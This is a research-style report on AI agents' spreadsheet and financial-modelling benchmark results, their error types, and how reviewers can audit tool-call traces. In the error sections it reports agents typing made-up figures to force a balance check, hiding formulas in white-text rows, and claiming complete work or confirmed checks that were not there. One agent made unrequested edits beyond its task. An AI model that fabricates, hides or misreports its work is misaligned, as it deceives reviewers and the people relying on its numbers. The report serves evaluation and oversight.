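The researchers allow a few violations because the LLM judge sometimes flags a criterion that the workbook actually meets. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of criteria at random, only 13% of flawless workbooks would show no violations on a task with 100 criteria.

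Formatting rules explain only part of the low pass rate. On tasks that Poeltl and colleagues rated Medium or harder, numerical accuracy was below 60%. The task with the daily ten-year model has 130 questions about the company's finances and value. Only one agent answered them all correctly, and its workbook still did not meet the quality criteria.

The tasks and the scoring rule both changed between August and October, so the drop from 72.6 to 16% doesn't mean that agents got worse. The earlier rule gave points for each part of the work, while the later one passed or failed the whole workbook. Which rule is more useful depends on the job. If a manager plans to rebuild half of an agent's draft anyway, partial credit is a reasonable measure of how much of it is worth keeping. The stricter score is closer to what matters when the workbook is going to a client, although a firm that doesn't care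 how numbers are aligned could reasonably accept more than 16% of the workbooks.

### Questions with more than one right item

Strict scoring also lowers results when the agent only has to answer a question. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested agents on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each about a complete workbook or data file. The agent had up to an hour to answer. An LLM judge, which could open the file, then checked the answer against about 11 criteria an expert had written for that request. The answer had to meet all of them to pass.

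In more than half of the tasks, the agent has to find every item in a set and include nothing else. In one task about tenancies in a rent workbook, Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, missed three that qualified only because the tenant had the right to end the lease early. Those rights were on a separate sheet, and a filter hid one of the rows. An answer like this can look complete because every tenancy it lists may be correct.

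Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of its attempts, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3%. The median across 20 model configurations was 19.3%. The models were current in September 2026, so their age doesn't explain the low scores.

These scores overstate how often an agent would fail on ordinary questions, because Garre and colleagues had each expert start from a workflow in which AI models had already failed. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but a finance team's daily questions would include many easier ones. The researchers also left out attempts that ran over the time limit or ended in a technical error, which raises the scores.

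### Getting the same task right every time

The scores so far mostly reflect single attempts, or averages over them. A team that uses an agent every month also needs to know whether it will succeed again. Artificial Analysis, another company that tests AI models, measured this with 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents. Each model answers every question five times, and the headline score, pass^5, is the share of questions it gets right on all five attempts (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent*, 2026).

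In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 54% of questions answered correctly on all five attempts. GPT-5.5 was slightly better on a single attempt, with 66% against 64%, but answered only 50% correctly on all five. On Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by early December with 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions.

The pass^k score is the average of p^k across all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task on one attempt. As the first section showed, an agent that solves 90% of tasks on one attempt may therefore solve anywhere from 59% to 90% of them on all five attempts.

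Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are a good example, because Artificial Analysis also reports how many questions it got right at least once. The first two rows below are the two extremes for an agent with the same single-attempt score:

| Agent | Average attempt | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 64% chance on every question | 64% | 99% | 11% |
| Always right or always wrong on a question | 64% | 64% | 64% |
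| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 81% | 41% |

Gemini got 41% of the questions right on every attempt, 19% wrong on every attempt, and the other 40% right on some attempts and wrong on others. That last group accounts for 23 of the 64 points in its single-attempt score, so more than a third of its correct answers were to questions it also got wrong at least once.

GPT-6.2 Astra is much more consistent. It answers 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, and its single-attempt score is at most 71.3%, the highest of any model on the leaderboard. At least 87% of its correct answers are therefore to questions it got right every time.

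Running an agent several times and comparing the answers would help a reviewer find some of the unreliable ones. If two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong. But if they agree, both may have made the same mistake, which could happen on the 19% of questions that Gemini never got right. Artificial Analysis rightly argues that users still have to check an answer that is only right at random, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. But a high pass^5 doesn't remove the need to check either. Even at 62.5%, the agent gets three in eight questions wrong at least once in five runs, and the user can't tell from a single answer whether the question is one of those.

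Some benchmarks instead report the best of several attempts, which makes the same inconsistency look like an advantage. *AIDABENCH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 603 data-analysis tasks, mostly with spreadsheet files. On tasks that required a new file, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.43% on one attempt and 66.28% on the best of three. A company would get the second result only if someone could pick out the right file each time. The researchers could do this because they had reference solutions, which a company wouldn't have for new work.

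### One model under several rules

Since each benchmark has its own tasks and harness, the gap between two of their scores has several possible causes. It helps to look at one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro has taken several of the tests above, and its scores range from about 10% to 85%:

| Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, financial modeling | Share of cells right | 85% |
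| Artificial Analysis | Right at least once in five attempts | 81% |
| Artificial Analysis | Right on an average attempt | 64% |
| Vals AI, Scratch mode | Partial credit for each check | 58% |
| Vals AI, Template mode | Cells that match the reference | 47% |
| Artificial Analysis | Right on all five attempts | 41% |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, financial modeling | Every cell right | 31% |
| Garre and colleagues | Every criterion met | about 10% |

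The 85% and the 31% come from the same 100 workbooks, so the scoring rule alone accounts for the 54-point difference. It also accounts for the differences between the 81%, 64% and 41%, which come from the same answers to the same 80 questions. The 10% is harder to interpret because that test combines a strict scoring rule with tasks chosen for their difficulty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer Google's best model. Gemini 4 Argon isn't on the official leaderboard yet, but it scores 28 points higher on Garre and colleagues' test and 23 points higher on Vals AI's, so it would probably complete more than 31% of the financial-modeling workbooks perfectly.

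## What mistakes do agents make in spreadsheets?

Agents mostly make mistakes in spreadsheets by writing formulas that don't fit the workbook or by reading or changing the wrong cells. They misunderstand the request less often. Many of these mistakes produce a believable number, and a few produce the correct one.

### What researchers found in failed runs

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FINCH*, read the failed runs of several agents on that benchmark and noted one main cause for each. For the Claude app with Sonnet 4.5, the causes were:

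| Main cause | Share of failures | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Formula reasoning | 35% | Misread the logic of existing formulas or wrote wrong new ones |
| Data retrieval | 25% | Took data from the wrong sheet, table, row or column |
| Code generation | 25% | Wrote a script that didn't run or didn't match the sheet's layout |
| Misunderstood task | 10% | Missed context in the files and delivered the wrong thing |
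| Rendering | 5% | Got the formatting or a chart wrong, or made a new file instead of editing the old one |

All the shares are multiples of five, so they are probably rough. Giving each run one cause also hides how one mistake leads to another. For example, an agent that reads the wrong column will usually also write a wrong formula.

In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the researchers read a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs, defined six categories, and used Claude Code to sort the failures. The most common categories were insufficient inspection, where the agent starts editing before it has seen enough of the workbook, and wrong target selection, where it performs the right operation on the wrong cells. The rest were misunderstood tasks, faulty output, running out of turns, and a catch-all category.

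These findings are more similar than they look, because the two studies classify errors differently. Dong and colleagues mostly classify them by what came out wrong, such as a formula or a script, while *SpreadsheetBench 2* mostly classifies them by what the agent did beforehand. A formula that points to the wrong row could count as formula reasoning in one study and insufficient inspection in the other.

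### Formulas that don't fit the workbook

One *SpreadsheetBench 2* task was to fill in 73 empty cells in a bank's financial model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its formulas from general financial knowledge. For example, it calculated book value per share by dividing total equity by the number of shares, the textbook definition. But the rows and columns in its formulas didn't match the workbook's layout, and only three of the 73 cells (4.1%) were correct. The agent also broke working formulas by filling cells that had to stay empty. One cell that should have contained 0.0236 displayed the error #VALUE! instead.

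In a model of Procter & Gamble, the same agent relied too much on a nearby formula. It had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio, and the next row had a similar ratio that counted both long-term and short-term borrowings as debt. The agent copied that part of the formula, but the reference solution counts only long-term borrowings. In one cell, the agent's ratio was 0.46 instead of 0.23. Many analysts include short-term borrowings, so this failure is more debatable than the banking one.

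Dong and colleagues found that models tend to rely on cell values and neglect the formulas behind them. In one pricing sheet, a column's header suggests that it measures daily exposure to a gas price, but its formula shows that it follows a 55-day payment schedule. An agent that reads only the header and the values will misuse the column, and every figure that depends on it will be wrong. Telling an agent to look at neighboring cells would therefore help only if the agent also worked out what those cells mean.

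Different models can also make the same mistake. On a task that Yen and colleagues rated very easy, all four models that could do the work in the researchers' harness included a $100,000 increase in customers' unpaid bills but missed the decrease that offset it. All four reported $100,000 too little cash in the second year, so a reviewer could not have caught the mistake by comparing their answers.

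### Right numbers without the right formulas

The first section mentioned an agent that added up the wrong four quarters of earnings and still got the expected result. Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a company earns 25, 24, 26, 25, 25 and 40 in six successive quarters, and the agent's formula always starts one quarter too early:

Quarter 5, correct: 24 + 26 + 25 + 25 = 100

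Quarter 5, agent: 25 + 24 + 26 + 25 = 100

Quarter 6, correct: 26 + 25 + 25 + 40 = 116

Quarter 6, agent: 24 + 26 + 25 + 25 = 100

The wrong formula makes no difference in quarter 5 but leaves the total 16 too low in quarter 6.

In the trading simulation from the first section, Claude's web version pasted in the results as numbers, so there were no formulas to read. A proper solution would have worked through the simulation step by step in extra columns, letting a reviewer follow each trade.

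Yen and colleagues found hardcoded values in the work of several other agents. Claude for Excel hardcoded an entire financial model, including revenue figures that should have been calculated as orders times price. In the researchers' harness, GPT-5.4 typed plain numbers into about a quarter of the cells on its answer sheets. The values that the Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro typed in were usually correct.

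Other typed numbers are made up. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance experts graded financial models built by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had entered implausible figures. A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, and a financial model usually has a row that checks this. If assets are 500 and liabilities plus equity add up to 480, an agent can type 20 into "other liabilities" and the check will show no difference. The error that caused the gap is still in the workbook but is harder to notice.

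Agents can also hide formulas. In one of the workbooks, the agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a data table, a built-in Excel feature that recalculates a result for different inputs. A reviewer looking only at the visible sheet couldn't tell that the results depended on those rows.

### Scripts that miss, and work that stops early

When a script crashes, the agent at least gets an error message to work from. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45% of the financial-modeling tasks in which it hit an error. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, fixed at least one error in 47% of such tasks but completed only 9% correctly.

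A script that runs on the wrong rows gives no warning. In one FINCH workflow, the agent has to check a headcount summary against the staff lists of 39 departments, whose sheets have slightly different layouts. If a script starts counting at row 5 on every sheet, it will miss the first person wherever the list starts at row 4.

BRTR's failures were mostly different from Sonnet 4.5's. Gulati and colleagues sorted its eight failures on the FINCH workflows into three groups: correctly written formulas that didn't calculate, missed steps or ignored constraints, and workbooks with incomplete sheets. They conclude that carrying out the work is now a bigger problem for BRTR than searching or planning. Eight failures are too few to say much about how common each type is. Different reviewers also graded the two agents, so some of the contrast may come from differences in what the reviewers accepted.

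A correct formula can fail to calculate because writing a formula into a file and calculating its result are separate steps. Yen and colleagues describe a task in which interest depends on debt, debt depends on cash flow, and cash flow depends on profit after interest. Excel can solve such a loop by repeating the calculation until the numbers settle. The software that Claude's web version used could not, and 1,044 of the workbook's 1,782 formulas returned a #VALUE! error.

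Unfinished work can be obvious or hidden by a false summary. ChatGPT for Excel built a working model for one competition task and created a sheet for the answers, but left that sheet empty. Grok 4.20 stopped after eight tool calls on a task whose reference solution has 20,925 formulas. It had added no formulas, but it reported a complete 30-year model and gave made-up answers, which would mislead anyone who didn't open the file.

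### Misread requests and faulty charts

Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to correct font colors in a spreadsheet model of the software company Atlassian. The workbook's convention was green for links to other sheets, blue for typed inputs and black for calculations. The agent identified this convention correctly, but then began a general audit and made 13 changes, most of them to formulas it hadn't been asked to fix. In one cell that only needed blue text, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3.

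In one chart task, the agent had to group sales columns by year. Its Python library didn't support that kind of chart, so the agent tried a workaround. It checked the result three times, but none of the checks confirmed that the chart was right. One search of the chart's code returned no matches, yet the agent then wrote that "the chart XML confirms all 4 series are present." The columns in the finished chart overlapped, and the chart met only three of 23 criteria.

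### Why existing faults are harder

As the previous section showed, Claude Opus 4.6 was much worse at repairing faulty workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* than at completing financial models. The repair tasks contain ten types of planted fault. The table lists them from easiest to hardest by the average score of the eight models:

| Planted fault | What is wrong | Claude Opus 4.6, cells right | Average of eight models |
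|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | A lookup formula searches the wrong range or has the wrong settings | 58% | 46% |
| Sign | A plus should be a minus, or the reverse | 87% | 37% |
| Double counting | A total includes the same value twice | 40% | 31% |
| Relative or absolute reference | A formula breaks when someone copies it to another cell | 57% | 31% |
| Color | Cells of the same kind have different colors | 49% | 28% |
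| Cross-sheet reference | A link to another sheet is missing or wrong | 44% | 27% |
| Units | A formula mixes units, such as thousands and millions | 45% | 26% |
| Embedded hardcode | A formula contains a typed number instead of a reference | 40% | 25% |
| Average | An average covers the wrong cells | 27% | 23% |
| Error message | A formula returns #REF!, #NUM! or similar | 18% | 15% |

The differences between models are large. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 87% of the cells affected by wrong signs, while GPT-5.2 fixed 20%. But there were only 100 tasks across ten types, so a handful of workbooks could produce that gap.

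It may seem odd that error messages are the hardest, because Excel points them out. But seeing a broken formula isn't the same as knowing how to repair it. Excel displays #REF! when a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists, and the lost address disappears from the formula. In the small valuation workbook from the first section, the formula might become:

`=Inputs!B1/(Inputs!B2-#REF!)`

The agent would have to work out which growth rate the missing cell held. The error message also spreads to every formula that uses the result. In one example, it fills most of a table of investment returns, so one missed repair leaves dozens of cells wrong.

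Most other faults give no sign that anything is wrong. When an agent writes a new formula, the instructions usually specify what to calculate, and an empty cell shows where. For a repair, the agent may be told only to "audit and fix this file thoroughly," and it has to search a workbook that averages 21 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 both spent more than 60% of their steps on these tasks inspecting the file. The agent also has to know what each formula was meant to do. For example, a formula that uses last year's growth rate is a fault only if its builder wanted the long-run rate.

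An agent can find a fault and still not fix it. In a model of Monro, a car-repair company, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified three cases of double counting but fixed only two. In the third, two lines of the balance sheet took the same lease debt from the same cells. The agent decided to deal with the clear problems first and never returned to this one, which left one figure at 1,259 instead of 1,094, or 15% too high. The researchers classified this as insufficient inspection, which seems wrong because the agent had found the fault. They knew it had from its written reasoning, which a trace like BRTR's would not include.

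The harness's instructions may partly explain the poor repair scores. Agents were instructed, including on repair tasks, to strictly avoid changing cells that already had values unless the task explicitly required it. In both the Monro and Atlassian runs, the agent said it would fix only clear problems. Different instructions might have produced better repair scores, though probably also more unwanted changes.

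### Have newer models changed the mix?

These detailed accounts of failed runs mostly cover models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Yen and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they describe particular mistakes only by older agents.

There is weak evidence that newer models leave out fewer steps. In March 2026, Dong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 of the FINCH workflows and found that it missed a critical step in only two runs. In its other failures, it took the right steps but made a mistake in at least one, such as a wrong formula in a script. The evidence is weak because they picked the 20 workflows as examples rather than at random, and they don't say how many runs failed in total.

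The best evidence on the newest models is indirect. Claude Fable 5.1 did much better on Vals AI's formula checks than on its number checks, which suggests that wrong inputs and errors carried from one calculation to the next now matter more than badly built formulas. Agents also still make mistakes because they inspect too little of a workbook, as when Muse Spark 1.3 missed tenancies in the rent workbook.

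### Where each mistake shows

The table is for a reviewer who has no reference solution and no copy of the original workbook. The first case is from the second section, where an agent read only 1,000 rows of a longer list of payments and named the wrong country.

| Mistake | Shows in the final number? | Shows in the workbook's formulas? | Shows only in the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval: only part of the payments list read | No, the answer is plausible | No, the agent wrote none | Yes, in the range it read |
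| Wrong cells: banking model | Partly, one cell shows #VALUE! | Yes | No |
| Wrong definition: debt-to-equity ratio | No, the ratio is plausible | Yes | No |
| Wrong formula, right result: four-quarter earnings | No | Yes | No |
| Hardcoded results: trading simulation | No | Yes, there are none | Only how the agent got the numbers |
| Made-up figures: forced balance sheet | No, the check shows no difference | Yes, as a typed number | No |
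| Formula that doesn't calculate: interest loop | Yes, as #VALUE! | Yes | No |
| Unfinished work: empty answer sheet | Yes, there is no answer | Yes | No |
| Misunderstood task: −0.3 changed to 0.3 | No | No, the cell holds a typed number | Yes, in the edit |
| Existing fault left in place: lease debt | No, the total is plausible | Yes, two lines use the same cells | No |
| Faulty output: sales chart | Yes, the columns overlap | No | Only the failed checks |

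## How does a reviewer check an answer against its trace?

A reviewer can follow each figure in the answer back to its cell and redo the arithmetic. This catches figures that the agent misread or made up, but not figures that it needed and never saw, so the reviewer also has to look for relevant parts of the workbook that are missing from the trace.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company with two divisions, North and South, keeps its yearly results in a 12-sheet workbook. A manager asks an agent with BRTR's search tools for the North division's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The agent answers that the margin was 15.0%, on revenue of $48.0 million and costs of $40.8 million. It adds that total costs agree with the Consolidation sheet.

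Its trace contains four calls. Each search returned several matches, and the table shows only the one the agent used, in $ million:

| Call | Request | Match the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_rows("North revenue")` | Revenue, row 4: North, 48.0 |
| 2 | `search_rows("North operating costs")` | Costs, row 4: North, 40.8 |
| 3 | `search_windows("operating costs by division")` | Costs, rows 4 to 6: North 40.8, South 52.2, total 93.0 |
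| 4 | `search_rows("total operating costs")` | Consolidation, row 9: total operating costs, 93.0 |

This looks like careful work. The agent found both figures and then, like the agent in the FRTR-Bench trace described earlier, checked them against a consolidation sheet.

But the workbook also has an Adjustments sheet, which none of the searches returned. One of its rows, labeled "Depot rent, S to N", moves $1.2 million of cost from South to North. The label contains neither "North" nor "costs", so the keyword search had little to match, and the search by meaning ranked other rows higher. North's costs should have been $42.0 million:

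Agent's answer: (48.0 − 40.8) / 48.0 = 15.0%

Correct answer: (48.0 − 42.0) / 48.0 = 12.5%

### The reviewer's steps

The reviewer has the answer, the trace and the workbook, but doesn't know about the adjustment. Each step deals with a different way the answer could be wrong:

1. Start from the claim. The 15.0% depends on two figures, 48.0 and 40.8, and one calculation. The reviewer now knows what to look for and doesn't have to read the trace from the top.
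2. Find the call that returned each figure. Call 1 returned 48.0 and call 2 returned 40.8. If no call had returned one of them, the agent might have made it up.
3. Open the cells. Revenue!B4 and Costs!B4 contain the same figures as the trace, and their labels give the right division, year and unit. This step would catch an agent that had used South's costs or last year's.
4. Redo the calculation. 7.2 / 48.0 is indeed 15.0%. The model did this division itself, so it isn't in the trace.
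5. List what the agent didn't open. The search results come from three sheets, so the reviewer goes through the names of the other nine. Most of them, such as Headcount, are unlikely to affect the margin. Adjustments might, and opening it reveals the $1.2 million.
6. Reconcile to a control total, which is a figure from another source that the answer should agree with. The finance department's report gives North an operating profit of $6.0 million, but the agent's figures imply $7.2 million.

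The agent left out a cost. Every figure it used is real and its arithmetic is right, so a reviewer won't find the error by tracing the figures, opening the cells or redoing the calculation. The reviewer can find it by looking at the list of sheets the agent didn't open.

The agent's own cross-check missed the error for a different reason. The adjustment moves cost from one division to the other, so the company's total stays the same:

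Before the adjustment: 40.8 + 52.2 = 93.0

After the adjustment: 42.0 + 51.0 = 93.0

A reviewer who reconciled to the company's total costs would also have found no difference. The control total has to be for North alone.

It helps to do both the reconciliation and the list. The control total shows that the answer is $1.2 million out, but not why. The list can lead to the cause, but only if the reviewer recognizes which sheet matters. The list would also miss an adjustment further down the Costs sheet, because that sheet appears in the trace. For an important figure, the reviewer should check which ranges the agent saw, not just which sheets.

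The reviewer also has to know how the company defines the margin. If it reports divisional margins before adjustments like this one, 15.0% is the right answer.

### How often the evidence is missing

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. In 22.8% of them, the main cause was that the agent never looked at the evidence it needed, as in the margin example. In the rest, the agent mishandled what it had found. In a quarter of all the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

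The proportions may differ for workbooks, but a reviewer needs to check both what the agent used and what it missed. Missing evidence caused 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that made the fewest calls, and 16% to 19% for those that made the most. A reviewer therefore has more reason to check what the agent didn't open when the trace is short.

Sometimes the trace contains evidence that the agent did not use. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial research agent that opened a company's annual report for 2024, although the one for 2025 was in the same search results. A reviewer who read only the opened report would find that its figures matched the answer. To see that a newer report was available, the reviewer also has to read the search results.

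### Why a raw log is slow to review

A reviewer could check the four calls in the margin example in a few minutes. But BRTR's median FINCH workflow took 37 calls, and the failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. Three quarters of those tokens were tool results, most of them unrelated to the error.

Checking a trace can take a long time. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven experts each spent more than 300 hours marking the errors in a total of 2,790 traces. They spent an average of at least 45 minutes per trace, even though language models had already suggested where the errors might be. An ordinary reviewer wouldn't have to label every error, but would still have to find the relevant calls.

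A log is also inconvenient to review because it runs from the first call to the last, while a reviewer usually starts with a claim and works backward. If the agent read a cost near the beginning and used it 50 calls later, the reviewer has to find the connection.

### How LEDGER reorganizes the log

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present software that turns the log into a graph. It runs alongside the agent and builds three layers. Here is how they might look for the margin example:

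| Layer | What it contains | Margin example | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls and results, in order | The request in call 2, and its result | A fixed program |
| Evidence nodes | One piece of work, or one file, table or chart | Call 2 together with its result; the Costs sheet | A language model |
| Workflow nodes | A phase of the job, such as inspecting, validating or making a claim | Calls 3 and 4, as validation | A language model |

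Labeled edges connect the nodes, and a language model chooses these too. There are six types:

- `frames` connects a requirement or plan to the work it shapes, such as the manager's question to the searches.
- `uses` connects a piece of work to its input, such as call 2 to the Costs sheet.
- `produces` connects a piece of work to something it created or changed.
- `informs` connects a result to a later step that it influenced.
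- `checked_by` connects a result to a check of it, such as North's costs to the comparison with the Consolidation sheet.
- `supports` connects evidence to the claim it justifies.

A reviewer could select the 15.0%, follow the `supports` edges to calls 1 and 2, and open the original records from there. This would speed up the early steps of the audit. But the graph would have no node for the Adjustments sheet, because the agent never accessed it. The `checked_by` edge could even mislead the reviewer, because it would show that the agent checked North's costs but not that the check was too broad to catch the error.

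How far a reviewer can trust each part depends on whether the program or the model produced it. The program copies the agent's session log unchanged and sorts its lines into types, flagging any it doesn't recognize. The model then decides which records belong together and how they are related. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so their dashboard keeps the original records available. They leave for future work a test of whether the model would build the same graph twice from the same session.

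LEDGER was tried on two sessions with OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5. In the data-analysis session, the agent had to clean hourly air-quality readings and find the hour when each pollutant peaks. Its first script crashed because a required software package wasn't available. The agent repaired the script, ran it again, and checked the resulting report, tables and chart.

In the graph, a reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back to the chart, and from there to the script, the crash, the repair and the successful run. A table of missing readings appeared next to the results, which was useful because a mistake in handling those readings would change the hourly averages.

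The other session involved adding a function to a code library. The agent's final message reported one passing test run, while the graph showed two test runs and which behavior each had covered. A reviewer would need that kind of detail to spot a check as weak as the one in the margin example.

Neither session shows that LEDGER helps people catch wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report no user study, no review times and no count of errors in the graphs. A later section covers experiments with reviewers.

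### Formulas as a second record

If the agent writes its answer into the workbook as a formula, a reviewer can check much of it without the log. In the margin example, the agent might have written:

`=(Revenue!B4-Costs!B4)/Revenue!B4`

The formula gives the source of each figure and the calculation, and Excel does the arithmetic. A reviewer can also see that it doesn't refer to the Adjustments sheet. If the adjustment is in Adjustments!C7, the correct formula would be:

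`=(Revenue!B4-Costs!B4-Adjustments!C7)/Revenue!B4`

The reviewer can test a formula as well as read it. If they typed 42.0 into Costs!B4 in a copy of the original file, the formula would change the margin to 12.5%. A hardcoded 15.0% would stay the same, and the reviewer would need the trace to find out where it came from.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that a program's code is separate from the application it produces, but in a spreadsheet "the artifact and the computation are the same object." The same can be true of charts. According to *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, a chart built inside Excel keeps its links to the cells it displays, which a reviewer can see in the "Select Data" window. A chart that the agent pastes in as a picture has no such links.

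*Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) points out that Excel's View Formulas setting makes it easy to check a workbook for formulas, labels and typed numbers, but that accuracy remains difficult to verify. The agent's margin formula would pass the easy checks and still return 15.0%.

Participants also told Sabouri and colleagues in interviews that large workbooks have too many formulas to click through one by one. The researchers tested their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, with 16 people. PISTA pauses after each important change and shows the formula it used, the range the formula reads and the cells it fills. If the same formula fills 500 rows, the reviewer can read it once instead of spot-checking the results.

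Software can also match figures to cells. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) describes a system that did this for four datasets and accepted a match only when the numbers agreed. It matched 6,305 of 6,332 figures. The 27 it couldn't match included default values that a program had filled in because the input cells were missing, and one of these was a zero that could pass for a real result. The paper notes that the matches show where the figures came from in the workbook but don't show that the original sources were accurate.

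A reviewer needs the trace as well as the formula, because the formula contains only the final calculation. The trace would show whether the agent overlooked the Adjustments sheet or read it and decided to leave it out.

### Software that looks for the faulty step

Several research groups have built tools that identify the step where a failed trace went wrong. This is usually the earliest uncorrected mistake that affected the result, and it can come many steps before the problem becomes visible.

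*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs. In half of them, the agent took at least 48 more steps after the mistake. In one run, a travel-planning agent treated nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. It later corrected a different error in the budget but left the hotel cost wrong.

The tools work in quite different ways:

- RecordRoute, by Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, doesn't use a language model. It learns from labeled failures which words, tool names and bits of error messages tend to appear in faulty steps. It then scores each step of a new trace and picks the highest.
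- SearchAuditor has a language model read the trace in three ways: as a whole, backward from each requirement in the question, and forward in time. The model then compares the three reports with the trace and makes a final choice.
- DRIFT, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, lists the agent's claims, checks whether the trace contains evidence for each, and finds the steps that relied on unsupported ones. This is the closest to the audit described above.
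- RCTA, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, summarizes parts of a long trace to find suspicious steps. It then checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error.

The table shows how often each tool named exactly the right step or, for DRIFT, the right short stretch of the trace:

| Tool | Failed traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 6,257 with planted errors | 91% |
| RecordRoute | 126 with natural errors | 37% |
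| RecordRoute | 218 with natural errors, in longer traces | 27% |
| SearchAuditor with GPT-5.5 | 1,243 from web searches | 45% |
| RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,140 long runs | 24% |
| DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 from research tasks | 24% |

The 91% is a poor guide to real use because it comes from short traces with planted errors. Those traces have about six records each, and a random guess scores about 31%. The 218 traces with natural errors average 27 steps, and a random guess scores 9%. RecordRoute does much better than guessing in both cases, but in the longer traces its first choice would send a reviewer to the wrong step almost three quarters of the time.

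A shortlist is more useful. On the 126 traces, which average about nine steps, RecordRoute ranked the right step in its top three 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a random ranking. Filtering out irrelevant steps first can also help a language model. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that doing so raised one method's accuracy by 8.1 points, to 50.0%.

The scores are low partly because people often disagree on the right step. When two annotators independently labeled the same *LongRCA Bench* trace, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements.

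*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from another dataset, in which a model kept sending a badly written request to a tool. The labels place the error in the tool call for two of the steps and in the model's output for the next two. A diagnostic tool that consistently chose either location would lose points.

It seems to be easier to identify what went wrong in a trace than where it went wrong. Galeone and colleagues ran an automated analyzer on 20 failed traces from a financial research agent and had four language models read the same traces without seeing its findings. The analyzer and the models identified the same fault in 75 of 80 comparisons, but placed it within five events of each other in only 45. Knowing the fault is usually more useful to a reviewer than knowing its location, since "used the wrong year's report" is enough to start checking.

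But the analyzer also made mistakes. It once reported that correcting a single choice would fix every later figure. In another run of the same task, the agent made that choice correctly and still failed all eight checks. A reviewer who read only the first trace would have had little reason to doubt the analyzer.

All these tests also use runs that the researchers knew were faulty, while a reviewer with a new answer doesn't know whether anything is wrong. RecordRoute picks a step from every trace it receives, even if the agent made no mistake. Even a real mistake may not make the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer.

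In the margin example, a tool that reads only the trace would find little evidence of a problem, because all four searches are reasonable and none of the results mentions an adjustment. A much simpler program would help the reviewer more by comparing the sheet names in BRTR's search results with the workbook's list of sheets and listing the nine that the agent never saw.

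## What does a tool-call trace prove, and what does it leave open?

A complete trace proves which calls an agent made and what the tools returned. It doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because the agent may have misreported a result, calculated the wrong thing, missed a relevant sheet or misunderstood the question. A reviewer can rule out some of these errors by rerunning calls and calculations, but has to use judgment for the rest.

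### From a log to a correct answer

Suppose a manager asks how much a group's revenue grew in 2025. The agent reads two cells and answers that revenue grew by 8.0%, from $125.0 million to $135.0 million. Seven things have to be true for the reviewer to rely on this answer. The table shows how each could fail even if everything above it holds, with amounts in $ million:

| What has to be true | How it could fail | What can establish it |
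|---|---|---|
| The calls ran as recorded | The log shows a read of the Actuals sheet, but the software opened Budget | A good log |
| No call is missing | An unlogged edit changed 2024 revenue from 128.0 to 125.0 before the agent read it | A good log |
| The figures come from the results | The tool returned 133.0 for 2025, but the model wrote 135.0 | Replay |
| The calculation is valid | The agent divided the increase by 2025 revenue and answered 7.4% | Recomputation |
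| The evidence is sufficient | A sheet the agent never opened restates 2024 revenue as 120.0, so growth was 12.5% | Judgment |
| The workbook is right | Someone typed 135.0 instead of 153.0, so growth was 22.4% | Judgment |
| The agent understood the question | The manager wanted growth without a newly bought company, which added 6.0, so the answer was 3.2% | Judgment |

Replay means running the recorded calls again on the same data. The reviewer can then compare the results with the answer and redo the calculation from the definition of growth, because repeating the agent's own division would only produce 7.4% again.

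Some made-up odds show how much each kind of check is worth. Suppose each of the seven has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is:

With no checks: 0.95^7 ≈ 70%

After confirming that the log is accurate and complete: 0.95^5 ≈ 77%

After replay and recomputation as well: 0.95^3 ≈ 86%

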